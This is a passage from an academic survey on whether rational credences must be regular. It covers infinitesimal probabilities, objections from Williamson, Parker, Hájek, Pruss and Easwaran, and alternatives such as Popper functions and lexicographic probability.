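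Infinitesimals let an agent with regular credences update on every possible proposition using only the ratio formula, which solves the problem of evidence with probability zero. But this solution lasts only until the agent learns something. Conditionalising still gives probability zero to whatever the evidence rules out, even when credences are hyperreal, so an agent that was wrong about its evidence cannot revive those possibilities unless, as Skyrms proposed, it uses infinitesimals to keep a record of its earlier credences.

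## Objections to infinitesimal probabilities and the replies

Critics argue that even with infinitesimals, an agent sometimes can't give every possibility a positive probability and still treat similar possibilities alike. They also argue that any fixed number system is too small for some sets of possibilities, and that nothing could determine which infinitesimal is an agent's credence in an ordinary proposition.

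### The same run, one toss later

In 2007 Timothy Williamson imagined a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let h be the probability that every toss lands heads, and k the probability that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. Every toss lands heads if and only if the first one does and all the later ones do. The tosses are independent, so h = ½ × k.
2. The run that begins with the second toss differs from the whole run only in starting a second later. So k = h.
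3. Therefore h = ½ × h, which is true only if h = 0.

Hyperreals follow the same rules of arithmetic as real numbers, so the last step holds for them too. An endless run of heads is possible, so if the argument is sound, regularity fails. A regular agent who gives the whole run an infinitesimal probability ε must give the later run 2ε.

Williamson supported the second step by adding another fair coin, whose tosses begin at the same moment as the first coin's second toss. The new coin's probability of landing heads forever should be h, because the starting time doesn't matter. It should also be k, because from that moment on the two coins are tossed at the same times.

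Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the two runs aren't exactly alike, because the later run contains only some of the tosses in the whole run. Matthew Parker answers in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (2012) that this difference is due entirely to the starting time. If it affected the probability, one could make an endless run of heads less likely just by starting a second earlier. Parker also reports Weintraub's suggestion that the runs differ in duration, and that duration can matter, as when one heats a rod for longer. But on any usual measure both runs last infinitely long, so Weintraub would need a notion of duration on which an endless stretch of time gets shorter when it loses its first second.

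In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Colin Howson (2016) objected to Williamson's claim that the two events are "isomorphic", or have the same structure. He pointed out that each possibility in the usual model is a complete endless sequence of results. "All heads" contains one such sequence, HHH…, while "heads from the second toss on" contains two, HHH… and THH…, and a set with one member can't have the same structure as a set with two. Howson also thought the argument had to be wrong somewhere, since Bernstein and Wattenberg had shown how to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability, and endless sequences of heads and tails can stand for those points.

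Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. Williamson matched each toss with the next one, and this matching preserves everything about the tosses except when they happen. Parker seems to be right. Bernstein and Wattenberg's result shows that an agent can consistently give the two runs probabilities of ε and 2ε, but it doesn't answer Williamson's complaint that the agent has no good reason to give them different probabilities.

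Parker also offers an argument for the second step, which Williamson had left largely implicit.

1. The laws of physics are the same at all times and places.
2. The chance of an event depends only on the laws and on what the local circumstances are like.
3. Therefore two events that differ only in when and where they would happen have the same chance.

Credences should normally match known chances, so an agent should also give such events equal credence. Lewis could hardly object to this step, because it applies the main principle of the paper in which he proposed regularity. A defender of regularity must therefore deny one of the two premises. Parker reports that the philosopher Thomas Hofweber denies the second.

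Howson also discussed a sequence of coin tosses with no first or last toss. In standard probability theory, shifting every result one place along such a sequence never changes a probability. Howson accepted that this theorem can fail for hyperreal probabilities, but he didn't expect the failure to worry mathematicians, who use hyperreal probabilities mainly to help prove results about ordinary ones. He returned to Williamson's argument in two 2019 papers. *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument* restates the argument in terms of such shifts and still rejects it, while *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* maintains that the argument could in effect have been refuted before Williamson published it.

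Treating infinitesimals as a mathematical aid would avoid the objection, but it would defeat Lewis's purpose in using them. Parker quotes Lewis's claim that "nothing with zero chance ever happens", which is about chances themselves. Lewis likewise meant infinitesimals to be a rational agent's actual credences.

### Renumbering the tosses

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers argue that Williamson mixed up two models. One model numbers the tosses from the first, and the other ignores the first toss and numbers from the second. Both models give the same infinitesimal probability to all the numbered tosses landing heads. So h (the probability that every toss lands heads) equals k (the probability that every toss after the first lands heads) if h comes from the first model and k from the second, but within a single model k is twice h.

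Parker replies that Williamson never needed two models. The runs are physically alike, so an accurate model has to give them the same probability, but no regular model that covers both can. If the numbering starts at the second toss instead, the same problem arises, because the new model gives the run starting with the third toss a higher probability than the run starting with the second.

Benci and colleagues make the same diagnosis of an argument they constructed about a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If each ticket has probability p of winning and someone removes one ticket before the draw, each remaining ticket's probability would seem to rise to p/(1 − p). But the urn still holds infinitely many tickets and looks the same, so each ticket's probability should still be p. If p = p/(1 − p), then p² = 0, so p = 0.

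Parker finds a different gap in this argument. Dividing by 1 − p is correct for an agent who learns that a particular ticket didn't win. Physically removing a ticket changes the lottery, and there is no general rule for how this affects the other tickets' chances. The formula might still be right for some lottery machine, and Parker uses this possibility against anyone who wants to give up regularity only where a symmetry argument applies. Suppose we add a detector to the machine that switches to a different way of drawing if a ticket is missing. The argument no longer works for the new machine, because removing a ticket now changes how the draw happens. But the two machines work in exactly the same way when all the tickets are present, so if a ticket's chance is 0 in the original machine, it must also be 0 in the new one.

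In their 2025 paper, Bottazzi and Katz question the use of an endless sequence, which they consider only one way to model a vast number of tosses. If we instead number the tosses from 1 to an infinitely large number H, the probability that they all land heads is 1/2^H. The probability that all the tosses after the first land heads is twice that, as we should expect with one toss fewer.

This is a good reason to choose a hyperfinite model for a long series of tosses. It doesn't answer Williamson, though, because his series has one toss a second forever, and Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge in a note that such a series can't be hyperfinite. An agent may think it very unlikely that such a series will ever take place and still be unable to rule it out. Regularity then requires the agent to give positive credence to the series taking place and landing heads every time, so the agent has to say how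 probable each run would be.

### Rotating a set of points

Parker has another symmetry argument that requires only one dart throw. Suppose we throw a dart at a round board, draw a line from the centre through the place where it lands, and choose the point where the line meets the edge.

Mark one point on the edge, then another one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, then another one radian beyond that, and so on without end. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no two marks ever coincide. Let C be the set of all the marks. Rotating C by one radian moves each mark to the position of the next, so the rotated set contains every mark except the first. By the addition rule,

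P(C) = P(first mark) + P(rotated C).

If the throw favours no direction, then C and rotated C have the same probability, and the probability of the first mark must be 0.

*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that a regular agent must give different probabilities to some sets that have exactly the same shape, even when neither is part of the other. This answers a defender of regularity who might say that rotated C is obviously less probable than C because it is only a part of C. Suppose the edge of the board is divided into arcs shorter than one radian. The rotation lowers the probability of C as a whole, so it must change the probability of the marks in at least one arc. But it also moves those marks completely off their original arc, so the original and rotated marks have no points in common. The paper proves similar results for sliding a set along a line and for reflecting it.

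These proofs assume only that the values used as probabilities can be ordered and added, and that adding a positive value always produces a larger one. Replacing Robinson's hyperreals with another system of infinitesimals therefore doesn't help. Williamson's argument also applies in any number system where only 0 equals half of itself.

Easwaran suggests that the problem lies in using numbers to make all these comparisons. In the example with two coins, the first coin seems more likely to land heads on every toss from the second on than to land heads every time, and the second coin's run seems neither more nor less likely than either of these. If all three had numerical probabilities that decided which was more likely, the second coin's probability would have to equal two different numbers. Easwaran thinks our intuition about the second coin goes no further than "neither more nor less likely",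 which leaves room for its run to be incomparable with the others. An agent who gives all three runs probability 0 can still consider the first coin likelier to land heads from its second toss on than every time, because the shorter run includes the possibility that every toss lands heads and also the possibility that only the first lands tails.

Benci and colleagues treat the circle like the coin, but Parker's argument involves only one probability function and one way of matching points to outcomes, so a defender of regularity has to say instead that a perfectly symmetrical throw is impossible. Parker admits that no standard physical principle guarantees that such a throw is possible. He tried to find a realistic case in quantum physics, using particles that briefly appear in empty space, but calls its success debatable. Observed frequencies could not settle the question, because they would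 fit equally well with a law that departs from perfect symmetry by an infinitesimal. Bottazzi and Katz are willing to relax the requirement of symmetry under every rotation to keep regularity, because they don't consider it an essential feature of the physical process.

Bernstein and Wattenberg's method keeps probabilities within an infinitesimal of being symmetrical, so the asymmetry could affect an agent's choice only between options whose expected utilities are otherwise equal. But the benefit of regularity is similarly small in these cases. An infinitesimal credence helps an agent learn only from evidence whose own probability was minuscule, and the betting argument for regularity depends on bets at exactly fair prices. An agent who knows of nothing that distinguishes one direction from another has a reason to treat all directions alike, and the arguments for regularity don't seem strong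 enough to override that reason.

### When the possibilities outnumber the values

Hájek extends the dart argument against real-valued regularity to the hyperreals. He imagines a dart that lands at random in the hyperreal interval from 0 to 1, which includes infinitesimals and numbers infinitely close to every real number in the interval. For any positive hyperreal δ, however small, each point lies in an interval of length δ. If the probability of an interval is its length, the probability of hitting a given point is at most δ for every positive δ, so it has to be 0. One could add smaller infinitesimals to the number system, but the same argument would then apply to a dart thrown at an interval of the new system, and Hájek calls this back-and-forth an "arms race".

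Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails if there are more possibilities than available probability values and every set of possibilities has a probability. His theorem doesn't require the possibilities to be equally likely. For infinite sets, one set has more members than another if every attempt to match them one to one leaves some of its members without a partner.

1. Put the possibilities in an order such that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. The axiom of choice guarantees that there is such an order.
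2. For each possibility x, consider the set of all possibilities that come before x.
3. If x comes before y, the set for y contains everything in the set for x, and also x itself. By regularity x has a positive probability, so the set for y is more probable than the set for x.
4. The sets for different possibilities therefore all have different probabilities, so there must be at least as many values as possibilities.

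Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, adds that a similar result holds without the axiom of choice, and that the values need only be partially ordered, meaning there may be pairs in which neither value is greater than or equal to the other. So this objection, like the symmetry arguments, isn't limited to Robinson's hyperreals.

Pruss's theorem doesn't quite cover Hájek's dart, because the hyperreal interval from 0 to 1 has just as many points as there are hyperreals. But having exactly as many values as possibilities isn't enough for regularity either. The proof uses a method that goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1904. Suppose again that every set of possibilities has a probability, and let each value label exactly one possibility, with different values labelling different possibilities. Start with the empty set. Its probability is 0, so add the possibility labelled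 0. The new set has a higher probability, and that value labels another possibility, so add that one too. Continue in this way, and after any infinite series of steps, carry on from the set of everything added so far. Each set contains all the earlier sets and something more, so by regularity its probability is a value that none of them had, and that value labels a new possibility to add. But the steps can continue past the size of any set, so the possibilities must eventually run out, which contradicts there always being a new one to add.

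Both proofs rely on a great many sets having probabilities. Suppose an agent gives probabilities only to finite sets of possibilities and to their complements, which leave out only finitely many possibilities. It can give each possibility the same infinitesimal ε, each set of n possibilities nε, and the complement of such a set 1 − nε. These credences are regular and satisfy the addition rule however many possibilities there are. So the obstacle is the number of possibilities combined with the demand for a probability for every set of them. Dropping this demand completely would go too far, because an agent with only these credences would have no opinion about whether a dart will hit the left half of the board.

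In *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, Hofweber accepts the mathematics but denies that it counts against regularity. He argues that we should start with the possibilities and choose numbers to suit them, rather than choose the numbers first and then look for a set of possibilities too large for them. He compares probabilities with sizes. No natural number measures the size of the collection of all natural numbers, so we use infinite cardinals for that, and no cardinal measures the collection of all cardinals. We don't conclude that the natural numbers are unsuitable for counting finite collections.

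For any set of possibilities, there is a hyperreal system that can give every non-empty subset a positive probability. If the agent has real-valued credences, there is a regular hyperreal function that differs from them by at most an infinitesimal. Both results use only the addition rule for finitely many propositions.

Hájek had anticipated this kind of reply, and objected that letting the range of a probability function vary would make the theory look very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber answers that it requires only a small change to the axioms. A probability function on Ω would take its values from a hyperreal system large enough for Ω, instead of always from the real numbers. A system as large as the collection of all subsets of Ω is large enough. When Ω is infinite, standard set theory does not settle how much larger than Ω this collection is. If the generalised continuum hypothesis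 is true, the collection is the next size up from Ω, and some hyperreal system of a given size can provide regular probabilities for every subset of Ω exactly when that size is greater than the size of Ω.

Hofweber's reply works for an agent whose doxastic possibilities form a definite set, because some number system is large enough for that set, whatever its size. But no number system is large enough for every agent, so a rule of rationality couldn't specify in advance which numbers credences may be. The reply also doesn't help with the symmetry arguments about the coin and the circle. Those arguments use only a countable sequence of tosses or marks, and adding more infinitesimals would not make h equal to ½ × h.

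### Trying to calculate an infinitesimal

Even if suitable infinitesimals exist, an agent may have no reason to adopt one of them as a credence rather than another. Suppose the endless run of heads in the coin example has an infinitesimal probability h. Easwaran considers how a defender of regularity might try to find a lower limit for h.

Let N be an infinitely large whole number, and imagine that the tosses continue past all the ordinary numbers until toss N. The probability that they all land heads seems to be 1/2^N, which is a positive infinitesimal. This outcome includes heads on every ordinary toss, so h must be at least 1/2^N. This fails as a reply to Williamson because the same reasoning applies to every infinitely large N, and for any infinitesimal there is an N for which 1/2^N is greater. So h would have to be greater than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real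 number, and no such number exists.

The calculation goes wrong because it applies the rule that N heads have probability 1/2^N to the set of ordinary tosses. That rule relies on mathematical induction, which holds for internal sets, and the set of ordinary tosses is external. The hyperreal model therefore can't be used to calculate the probability that all of them land heads. Easwaran concludes more generally that calculating within the model can produce an infinitesimal probability only for a proposition that itself mentions something like N. For an ordinary proposition that the model can express, the result must be the same as it would be with real numbers, which is 0 for the dart hitting the centre line.

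An infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition must therefore come from outside the model, as it does in Bernstein and Wattenberg's method.

### Could a physical agent have a hyperreal credence?

Easwaran argues that even a value from outside the model could not be the credence of a physical agent. He uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking them.

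1. There is a function that takes a complete mathematical description of the physical world, an agent and a proposition, and gives the agent's credence in that proposition.
2. This function is not so complex that ZF can neither prove nor disprove its existence.
3. Real numbers are enough to describe every physical quantity.
4. ZF can neither prove nor disprove the existence of a function that takes real numbers as inputs and gives non-real hyperreals as outputs.
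5. Therefore credences in ordinary propositions do not have non-real hyperreal values.

The first premise is that two physically identical worlds can't differ in what someone believes. An agent's credences can still depend on things outside the brain, and the brain doesn't have to contain a separate record of each credence. Someone could reject the premise, but Easwaran thinks they should do so for reasons from the philosophy of mind, not just to save regularity.

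Easwaran supports the second premise by comparing it with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, can carry out any intuitively possible computation. Some philosophers extend this thesis to all mental or physical processes. That stronger version is controversial, but the second premise requires far less. ZF can prove the existence of many functions that no computer could calculate, including the one that specifies which programs eventually stop. People who think that physical processes go beyond Turing machines don't usually think that those processes also go beyond ZF.

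The third premise is an assumption about physics. If the voltage across part of a brain could take hyperreal values, a credence that depended on this voltage might too. Easwaran notes that even this might not save regularity. A dartboard in such a world could have a point for every hyperreal position, and the probability of hitting any one point would have to be smaller than any infinitesimal the physics provided. As in Hájek's arms race, the agent's credences would need finer distinctions than the physical quantities on which they depend.

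The fourth premise is the mathematical result that, given an infinitely large N, one can define a set of endless coin-toss sequences that has no ordinary probability. One such set contains the sequences that would have heads in position N if we extended them into the hyperreals. Swapping heads and tails throughout turns this set into its complement, so any probability it had would be 1/2. But changing finitely many ordinary tosses never affects position N, and by a standard theorem, a set with this property has probability 0 or 1 if it has one at all. So the set has no probability. Robert Solovay and Hugh Woodin showed, assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist, that it is consistent with ZF that no sets of this kind exist. It is then also consistent with ZF that there are no functions from real numbers to non-real hyperreals. With the axiom of choice, one can prove that such functions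 exist.

Bayesians idealise in other ways, for example by supposing that agents know every truth of logic. Easwaran replies that those idealisations remove a limitation, like a physicist's assumption that a surface has no friction. An actual agent could get steadily closer to knowing all of logic, but hyperreal credences would add a kind of structure that no physical agent has even to a small degree.

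The second premise seems easiest to doubt. Most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, and so believe that functions from real numbers to hyperreals exist. ZF can't prove that they do, but that alone doesn't show that a physical agent's credences couldn't follow one. Still, a defender of regularity should be able to explain how physical facts would determine which of these functions the credences follow, and Easwaran's argument makes it hard to see what the explanation could be.

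One could also avoid the argument by treating the numbers as tools, as Hofweber does when he discusses measurement. If an agent considers one extremely unlikely proposition twice as likely as another, we could represent this with 2ε and ε without supposing that ε is part of the agent's state of mind. Easwaran has no objection to using hyperreals this way, as long as we don't treat every distinction between them as significant. But then the agent's credences would not literally be infinitesimal numbers, whereas Lewis thought they were.

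### More than one set of infinitesimals

Hájek had earlier made a related complaint, that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable" because we can't pick out which infinitesimal belongs to a given proposition. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, replies that the axiom of choice does not make it impossible to specify a hyperreal system. Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined one in 2004. Pruss adds that, for all we know, we may also be able to specify particular infinitesimals within such a system.

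This answers the complaint that nobody could say which numbers they meant. It doesn't refute Easwaran's fourth premise, since Kanovei and Shelah use the axiom of choice to show that something satisfies their definition. Pruss also thinks that a form of the objection survives, because a regular agent could always have had different infinitesimal credences that served equally well.

Nothing in a fair infinite lottery seems to make an infinitesimal ε, rather than 2ε, the right probability for each ticket. Any hyperreal probability is the sum of the nearest real number and a remainder, which is 0 or infinitesimal and may be negative. Suppose we keep the real part of every probability and double the remainder. Each ticket's probability changes from ε to 2ε, and the probability that some other ticket wins changes from 1 − ε to 1 − 2ε. The new probabilities still satisfy the addition rule, and every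 possibility still has a positive probability. The tickets remain equally likely, and any proposition that was more probable than another still is. If there are finitely many possible payoffs and their utilities are real numbers, the agent also ranks all its options in the same order as before.

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, reply that Pruss's alternative probability functions are all external. Robinson's transfer principle extends ordinary mathematical reasoning to the hyperreals only for internal sets and functions. The doubled function is external because it is defined by rounding hyperreals to the nearest real number. In a hyperfinite lottery with N equally likely tickets, an internal function must give each ticket probability 1/N, because the N probabilities must add up to 1, and probabilities of 2/N would add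 up to 2. A companion paper, *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020), calls the charge of underdetermination "baseless" for this reason.

This is a good reply if N is already fixed. But an agent modelling a physical lottery or spinner also has to choose N, and nothing about the physical process seems to favour N over N + 1 or 2N. Replacing N with 2N halves each ticket's probability by an entirely internal method.

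For a lottery on the ordinary natural numbers, Benci and colleagues' theory requires a similar choice, between ultrafilters that treat different sets of stages as large. Wenmackers and Horsten, in a passage quoted in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, reply that another ultrafilter would give probabilities with "the same standard part but infinitesimal differences", where the standard part is the nearest real number. This is true of the probability that the winning number is even, but other probabilities can change much more. Tickets whose numbers have an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the first 999 tickets, 9% of the first 9,999, 91% of the first 99,999, and so on. Depending on the ultrafilter, the probability that one of them wins can be close to 0.91 or to 0.09.

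De Finetti's approach has the same problem, though it uses only real numbers. A fair lottery with finitely additive probabilities also doesn't determine the probability that the winning number has an odd number of digits. Bottazzi and Katz (2025) make a broader point about a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle. People usually want its probabilities to satisfy certain conditions, but no selection of those conditions determines a unique model, whether the probabilities are real or hyperreal. Bottazzi and Katz don't regard this as a defect, because different models may capture different aspects of the same process.

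Real-valued probabilities are therefore underdetermined too, but infinitesimal ones are underdetermined even for simple events. Countable additivity and symmetry under every rotation together fix the real-valued probability that the spinner stops in any given arc or at any given point. They leave open only the probabilities of complicated sets to which the usual measure of length assigns no value. With infinitesimals, even the probability of a single point depends on an arbitrary choice.

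A defender of regularity could try to avoid some of this arbitrariness by using John Conway's surreal numbers, which Easwaran mentions as an alternative. His argument about physical agents concerns only Robinson's hyperreals. The surreals also include infinitesimals, but one can construct the surreals in a very weak set theory and name particular infinitesimals, such as 1/ω, where ω is the first number larger than every ordinary whole number. The defender would need a new method of assigning surreal probabilities, because Bernstein and Wattenberg's method leads to sets that ZF can't prove to exist. Bottazzi and Katz argue that number systems without the transfer principle, in which they include the surreals, also allow a less expressive theory of probability than the hyperreals do. Surreal arithmetic also follows the usual rules, so an agent who gave Williamson's endless run a positive surreal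 probability would still have to consider the same run twice as likely if it started one toss later.

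## Taking conditional probability as basic

An agent without infinitesimal credences can give credence 0 to the dart's hitting the exact centre and still keep the possibility open through its conditional credences. The ratio formula leaves credences conditional on that hit undefined, so the agent needs conditional credences that its unconditional credences don't determine.

### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

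Hájek treats the ratio formula as a theory of conditional probability, a concept people already had, and so as something that could be wrong. Anyone may define P(A|B) as shorthand for a ratio, but philosophers also use P(A|B) to explain learning, confirmation and conditional statements, and for that they need the ordinary concept.

His counterexamples assume very little. He takes it as self-evident that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. If a fair coin is unrelated to the dart, then heads has probability 1/2 given that the dart hit the centre. The formula gives neither value when the condition has probability 0.

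Regular credences would deal with these cases, but Hájek has others about objective chance. Suppose a coin landed heads at noon. Lewis thought that the past is no longer chancy, so at 12:01 the chance that the coin landed tails is 0. The chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, should still be 1, but the formula leaves it undefined. If the world is deterministic, every false proposition about the future also has chance 0, and the same problem arises. Hájek objects that the success of an analysis of conditional probability shouldn't depend on whether the world is deterministic.

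He also thinks that a conditional probability can be exact when the unconditional ones are not. For example, an agent's credence in rain might be a range from 1/2 to 3/4, while its credence that a fair coin lands heads, given rain, is exactly 1/2. This argument is less convincing, because we can represent the agent by a set of probability functions and apply the formula to each one, which gives 1/2 every time. That won't work if the agent's credence in the condition is undefined, as some philosophers think it is for a person's own future choices.

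Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. When P(A and B) and P(B) both have exact values and P(B) isn't 0, the probability of A given B must equal their ratio. But he takes conditional probability as basic and analyses unconditional probability in terms of it.

### Popper's axioms

Karl Popper gave axioms for conditional probability that don't mention unconditional probability. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, use a version with four axioms:

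1. P(A|A) = 1.
2. Unless P(not-A|A) = 1, the probabilities given A obey the usual axioms, with the addition rule for finitely many propositions.
3. P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|A and C).
4. If P(A|B) and P(B|A) are both 1, then P(C|A) = P(C|B) for every C.

The unconditional probability of A is its probability given something certain, P(A|Ω). Putting Ω for C in the third axiom gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), so the ratio formula still holds whenever the condition has positive probability. Under Popper's axioms, therefore, a hypothesis with credence 0 still has credence 0 after conditionalising on evidence that had positive credence.

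The exception in the second axiom is meant for contradictions. Given a contradiction, a Popper function assigns 1 to every proposition.

Even when the conditions have probability 0, the agent can't choose its conditional credences freely. Let x, y and z be three points on the dartboard, and suppose the agent's credence in x given "x or y" and its credence in y given "y or z" are both 1/2. By the third axiom, x and y must be equally likely given "x, y or z", and so must y and z. Each therefore has credence 1/3 given "x, y or z", so the credence in x given "x or z" must be 1/2.

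*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) sets out Alfréd Rényi's version, which begins by specifying which propositions one can condition on. A contradiction is never among them. Any permitted condition has probability 1 given itself, and the addition rule holds given each condition. If A entails B, B entails C, and both B and C are permitted conditions, then P(A|C) = P(A|B) × P(B|C).

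Halpern gives an example in which these rules are too weak because the agent can condition on too few propositions. The agent can condition only on pairs drawn from four possibilities. Given the relevant pairs, the first possibility is as likely as the second and half as likely as the third, and the third is as likely as the fourth. The fourth should therefore be twice as likely as the second, but the rules let the agent treat it as half as likely, because the multiplication rule never applies to two different pairs. Halpern mostly considers what he calls Popper spaces, in which an agent that can condition on a proposition can also condition on anything that proposition entails. This requirement excludes the example, because the agent would have to be able to condition on all four possibilities together, and no probabilities for the four would fit these comparisons.

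Popper's own axioms leave a different gap, because they allow an agent to treat a possible proposition A as if it were a contradiction, with P(not-A|A) = 1. Such an agent would have no usable credences if it learned A. To ensure that an agent can update on anything it could learn, we must also require that for every non-empty proposition B, its credences given B form a probability function. So if we drop regularity as a requirement on unconditional credences, we need a similar requirement on the propositions we conditionalise on. This seems reasonable, since the new requirement puts no limit on how low an unconditional credence may be.

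### Credences in layers

Kemeny described a way to construct such conditional probabilities in his 1955 paper on fair bets. As Easwaran explains it, Kemeny considered a language that can describe the world in only finitely many complete ways. If credences are regular, each complete description gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Without regularity, we need a series of weight assignments. The weights in each assignment still add up to 1, but each description gets a positive weight in exactly one assignment. To find P(A|B), we take the first assignment that gives B a positive weight and apply the ratio formula there.

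Later writers call this lexicographic probability, because one compares two series of numbers like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. In the modern version, each layer is a probability function, and every non-empty proposition has positive probability in some layer. An agent that learns B drops every layer in which B has probability 0 and conditionalises each of the others on B. The first remaining layer gives the agent's credences at any time.

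Suppose there are four possibilities, a, b, c and d. The first layer gives probability 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b, and the second gives 0.25 to c and 0.75 to d.

| What the agent learns | Layer that gives its credences | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| "c or d" | Second | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "b or c" | First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "b or c", then "not b" | Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

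Learning "c or d" raises the agent's credence in c from 0 to 0.25, because "c or d" has credence 0 in the first layer. Learning "b or c" leaves its credence in c at 0, because b has credence 0.3 in the first layer, and so does "b or c". But c is still in the second layer, and if the agent then rules out b, its credence in c rises to 1.

The example passes the test of giving every possibility some route to high credence, since c reaches 1 if the agent learns c. It also passes the test of having a defined update for everything the agent could learn, because each possibility has positive probability in one of the layers. It fails the test of withdrawing mistaken certainties. After learning "c or d", the agent has only the second layer left, which assigns probability 0 to a, so the agent can't condition on a even if a was true all along. A Popper function has the same defect if the agent updates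 it in the obvious way, where the new credence in A given C after learning B is the old credence in A given "B and C". If C contradicts B, every proposition then gets probability 1 given C, because "B and C" is a contradiction.

Halpern describes the layers as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on the first until it observes something to which that hypothesis gave probability 0, and then moves on to the next. This works well when the first hypothesis rules out some observations completely. If an agent is initially certain that a coin always lands tails, and has "always heads" in its second layer, a single head is enough to change its mind.

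Layers work badly when the first layer makes the evidence improbable rather than impossible. Suppose the first layer contains the fair coin and the 80% coin from the earlier example, and the second contains "always heads". Every finite run of heads has a positive probability in the first layer, so the agent never moves on to the second. A hypothesis that we test by accumulating evidence therefore still needs a positive real probability in the first layer if the agent is ever to accept it.

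Game theorists also want an account of evidence with probability 0. A player who is certain that an opponent won't make a particular move may still have to consider how everyone would respond if the opponent did. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economists Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) wanted conditional probabilities to exist given any event. They also wanted agents to avoid an action whenever some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

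Layers achieve the second aim by breaking ties. A free bet that pays $1 if c is true has an expected value of 0 in the first layer and 25 cents in the second. Declining the bet has a value of 0 in both, so the agent accepts it. The agent won't pay even a cent for the bet, because it would then lose a cent in the first layer, and the second layer matters only when options tie in the first. An agent with an infinitesimal credence in c would make the same choices.

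### Do the systems come to the same thing?

We can restate the four-possibility example with infinitesimals by giving the second layer an infinitesimal weight e and the first layer a weight of 1 − e. The credence in c is then 0.25e. Learning "c or d" raises it to 0.25e/e = 0.25, as before. Learning "b or c" leaves it infinitesimal, and the nearest real number is 0.

In 1994 Vann McGee proved that if we take any hyperreal probability function and round each conditional probability to the nearest real number, we get a Popper function, and that every Popper function arises in this way. He concluded that the two approaches amount to the same thing.

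Halpern proves essentially the same theorem but doubts this conclusion, because rounding can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 + e that a coin will land heads and 1/2 − e that it will land tails, where e is infinitesimal. The agent prefers a bet that pays $1 on heads to one that pays $1 on tails. But it prefers a bet that pays $1.01 on tails, or any other real amount above $1, to the $1 bet on heads.

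No Popper function reproduces these preferences. With only two possibilities, the only credences to choose are those in heads and in tails. If both are 1/2, the agent has no preference between the $1 bets. If the credence in heads is higher, say 0.51, the agent prefers the $1 bet on heads even to a bet on tails that pays $1.02, since 0.49 × 1.02 is less than 0.51.

Layers can reproduce the preferences if they overlap. The first layer gives 1/2 to each side of the coin, and the second gives 1 to heads. Heads then has positive weight in both layers, which breaks Kemeny's rule that each possibility has positive weight in only one. Halpern shows that when there are finitely many possibilities, layered systems that follow Kemeny's rule match Popper functions exactly. Those that allow overlaps match hyperreal probabilities in the sense that both lead to the same preferences between options with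 real-valued payoffs.

The agent with credences 1/2 + e and 1/2 − e shows that the systems differ as theories of choice, but the difference matters less for learning. Rounding changes every conditional credence by at most an infinitesimal, so evidence that would make a hypothesis credible before rounding would still make it credible afterwards.

With infinitely many possibilities, layers can also fail to match Popper functions. In an example that Halpern credits to Robert Stalnaker, there is a fair lottery on the natural numbers, and the agent has credences only about finite sets of tickets and sets that leave out finitely many tickets. Each finite set has credence 0, but given that the winner is in a particular finite set, its members are equally likely. A Popper function can represent these credences, but a series of layers can't. If one could, there would be a first layer that gives some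 finite set a positive probability. Any two tickets are equally likely given that one of them wins, so this layer would have to give every ticket the same positive probability. But then the probabilities of enough tickets would add up to more than 1.

Rényi's own layered systems avoid the problem because the numbers in a layer don't have to add up to 1. The second layer can count tickets, so a set of three gets the value 3. Bas van Fraassen found another solution, in which each layer covers only some of the propositions. If every layer must be a countably additive probability function defined on all the propositions, a 1986 theorem of Wolfgang Spohn's restores the match between layers and countably additive Popper functions. The layers may then overlap to a limited extent, but each must give probability 0 to the sets on which later layers concentrate their probability.

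Brickhill and Horsten compare Popper functions with the non-Archimedean probabilities of Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers. They worry that Popper's axioms are less obviously about probability than Kolmogorov's. Popper's axioms allow the probabilities of infinite sets to have nothing to do with the probabilities of the possibilities in them. Brickhill and Horsten respond by proving that every non-Archimedean probability function is infinitesimally close to some Popper function, and that every finitely additive Popper function is infinitesimally close to some regular non-Archimedean one. The two functions can't always be defined on the same set of possibilities, because the non-Archimedean theory never makes one possibility infinitely more probable than another.

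Brickhill and Horsten also show that one can order non-Archimedean probabilities lexicographically. This doesn't conflict with Halpern's results, because he requires the layers to form a series with a first member, and the degrees of infinitesimality in their systems needn't form such a series. They think the theorems should reassure anyone who trusts one of the three approaches and doubts the other two. But the reassurance depends on already trusting one of them, and someone who rejects infinitesimals because of the symmetry arguments may wonder whether Popper functions face the same problem.

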